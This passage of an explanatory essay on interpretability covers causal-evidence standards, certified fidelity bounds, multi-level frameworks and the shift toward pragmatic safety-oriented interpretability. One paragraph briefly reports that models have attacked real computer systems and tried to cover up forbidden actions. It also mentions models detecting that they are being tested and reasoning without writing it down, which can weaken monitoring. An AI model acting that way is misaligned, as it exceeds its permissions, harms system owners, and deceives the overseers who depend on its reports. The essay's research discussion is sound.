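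### How strong is the causal evidence?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match their claims to their evidence. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder and illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Example of evidence | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse | The layer computes refusal |
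| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The same change would work on other prompts |

The unused judgement in the hand-built network meets only the first standard. It perfectly predicts whether the first pair matches, but changing it doesn't affect the network's answer.

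Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often such claims go beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the experiments justified. The classification relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure partly reflects writing habits. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

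A common mistake is to treat a sufficient cause as the only one. If transplanting the activations of three attention heads restores a behaviour, those heads are enough to produce it under the tested conditions. The model might still produce the behaviour without them, and other heads might produce it equally well. These possibilities need separate tests.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, we have to decide which change in its activations counts as recognising harm, which is again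 the problem of choosing a map.

Evidence can also be weak because there is too little of it. A researcher who keeps checking the IIA during an experiment and stops when it looks good will tend to report a figure that is too high. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as estimates of an average over a stated range of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests fixed in advance, a standard bound gives

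n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where n is the number of tests, ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk of missing the true value. An IIA accurate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 interventions. To get within one point takes about 18,400. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks, and methods that concentrate on likely failures without biasing the result.

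In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a layer, then swapped some of the remaining units between runs. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. So a fidelity score means little without a description of the interventions used to measure it.

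In another experiment, Asiaee tested proposed circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. A circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the model's normal behaviour on average, and one of thirteen heads recovered 97.2%. About 100 tests were enough to certify that either circuit recovered at least 90%. Precise scores were therefore little help in deciding which circuit was the better explanation. Asiaee points out more generally that the method certifies how well an explanation scores, not whether the score captures the mechanism. A contrived map that scored 100% would therefore also be certified as scoring highly.

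### Several kinds of evidence at once

Since every single test has gaps, some researchers ask for several kinds of evidence. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, extend Marr's three levels to four by adding the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. For recalling that Paris is the capital of France, the levels might be:

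- The problem is to complete a fact, given its subject and relation.
- The algorithm favours answers associated with France and answers associated with "capital", then picks the one that does best overall.
- The basic operation is a memory that recognises a pattern and returns whatever goes with it.
- The implementation is a set of layers in the network that can act as such a memory.

Each level limits what can be true at the others. Researchers can rule out an algorithm if the network's layers can't perform its basic operations. They can also use an algorithm to work out what to look for in the layers. Vilas and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain areas take part in processing speech, but they understood each area's role much better once they had proposed the steps of the computation.

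They also call for severe tests, which would probably have exposed an explanation if it were false. By this standard, a perfect IIA from a very flexible map is almost no evidence for an explanation, and neither are the causal experiments that supported the coset reading of permutation networks, because both can succeed when the explanation is false. Vilas and colleagues suggest checking a method on systems whose design is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor.

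Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles, along with a general warning that every result depends on how one measures. Researchers should:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
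4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the first choice if necessary.

The second principle deals with the rewired circuit, whose D1 stands for information that the hand-built network contains but does not use. The third, which is the most useful addition, distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its role is the particular job it does. Hu and colleagues mention experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region soon sang again. The temporary silencing had disturbed other areas that could work without the region, so it gave a misleading idea of the region's role.

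The hand-built network has a simpler version of the problem. If we set its first two units to zero, eight of the sixteen answers change, so the units are clearly relevant. But this doesn't show that they hold the judgement on the first pair. The same eight answers would change if the units simply stored the first two discs for later layers to compare, because setting them to zero would then be like replacing both discs with white ones.

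We can tell these roles apart by replacing only the first unit's value with its value from another input. If the unit stored the first disc, this would have the same effect as replacing that disc with the other input's first disc. But the two changes give the same answer in only 9 of the 16 combinations of first pairs, so the units don't store the discs.

The fourth principle concerns organisation, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the delay ended. So each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have revealed.

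Neither framework includes a rule for choosing when its criteria conflict. Both rely on examples for support, and nobody has yet compared explanations from researchers who follow these principles with those from researchers who don't. The frameworks are more useful for finding missing evidence than for ranking two explanations that have each passed several tests.

### What is the explanation for?

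Because the best explanation depends on its purpose, the standard for choosing one may too. Joshi and colleagues suggest that some uses require researchers to identify a network's variables more exactly than others do. To sort inputs into two classes, researchers need only preserve a straight boundary between them. To steer a model towards a concept, they need to identify the right group of directions, but not necessarily each direction in it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they need to identify the individual variable. These proposals still need to be tested.

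A related disagreement is whether to aim for complete circuits or for useful tools. Leo Gao defends the search for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, arguing that deeper understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and that it now measures its progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as an influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

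Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. It used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving and already supported some of the company's monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

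Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

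These two purposes need different standards. A monitor has to detect bad behaviour without raising false alarms, and it could do so using a signal that is only correlated with the behaviour, as long as the signal remains reliable. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular system is asking whether the model would have acted differently in that case if something inside it had been different. This is a counterfactual question, which is on the top rung of the causal ladder. So practical aims don't always lower the standard of explanation, even if they remove the need for a complete circuit.

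Joshi and colleagues raise another objection to judging methods only by success on practical test tasks. Success on a test is evidence of success at the real goal only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the test but fail in practice. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. These probes stopped working well when the inputs changed. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should choose better tests, including ones with changed inputs. This seems right, but choosing such tests well requires some idea of how the tool might fail, which is the sort of knowledge the ambitious programme is meant to provide.

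### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the standards to the four descriptions of the hand-built network. The lengths use the plain codes from before, with rules written as lists and 32 bits for each weight.

| Standard | Lookup table | Three-step algorithm | Rewired circuit | Network's equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear map finds its variables | Has none inside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
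| Answers for ten shapes | Only the 16 listed | All 10,000 | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |
| Foresees the error on 0, 1, 0, 200 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Length for two colours | 16 bits | 22 bits | 30 bits | 1,152 bits |
| Length for ten shapes | 10,000 bits | 214 bits | 10,110 bits | 1,152 bits |
| Agreement under interchange interventions | Nothing to test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every internal variable affects the answer | Has none inside | Yes | No, D1 is idle | Yes |
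| Most useful for | Checking known answers | Reasoning about the task | Showing that a judgement is present but unused | Copying the network or finding rare errors |

For the circuit to cover ten shapes, its rule for D2 must be worded as "the two judgements agree", because a list of the answers for discs is not enough. But that rule is the three-step algorithm written as a single variable, so the circuit gives the right answers by using the algorithm without showing its steps.

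Linear maps and interchange interventions can't distinguish the algorithm from the circuit, even with perfect scores and unlimited data. The circuit is the worse match because it is longer and one of its variables does nothing. A rule against idle variables would exclude the circuit but not the lookup table, which passes some of the causal standards because it has no internal variables to test. Researchers who use those standards also need to require that an explanation describe something inside the network.

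The equations are the most accurate, including on inputs where the network makes mistakes. If researchers valued only accuracy, they would always choose the network as its own explanation. Description length counts against this choice under the plain code, but under the more economical code the equations take 200 bits and are shorter than the algorithm for ten shapes. The algorithm still has the advantage that a person can use it without calculating, which none of the other measures captures.

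No standard favors the same description in every situation, and there is no agreed way to weigh the standards against each other. It seems sensible to fix the purpose and the range of inputs first, then discard descriptions that fail severe tests within that range or contain idle variables, and finally choose the one its readers can use most easily. By this procedure, the three-step algorithm suits someone who wants to know how the network handles ten shapes. An engineer who has to guarantee the network's answers for items numbered up to 1,000 needs the equations, or the algorithm with a warning about cases where one distance is more than 199 times another.
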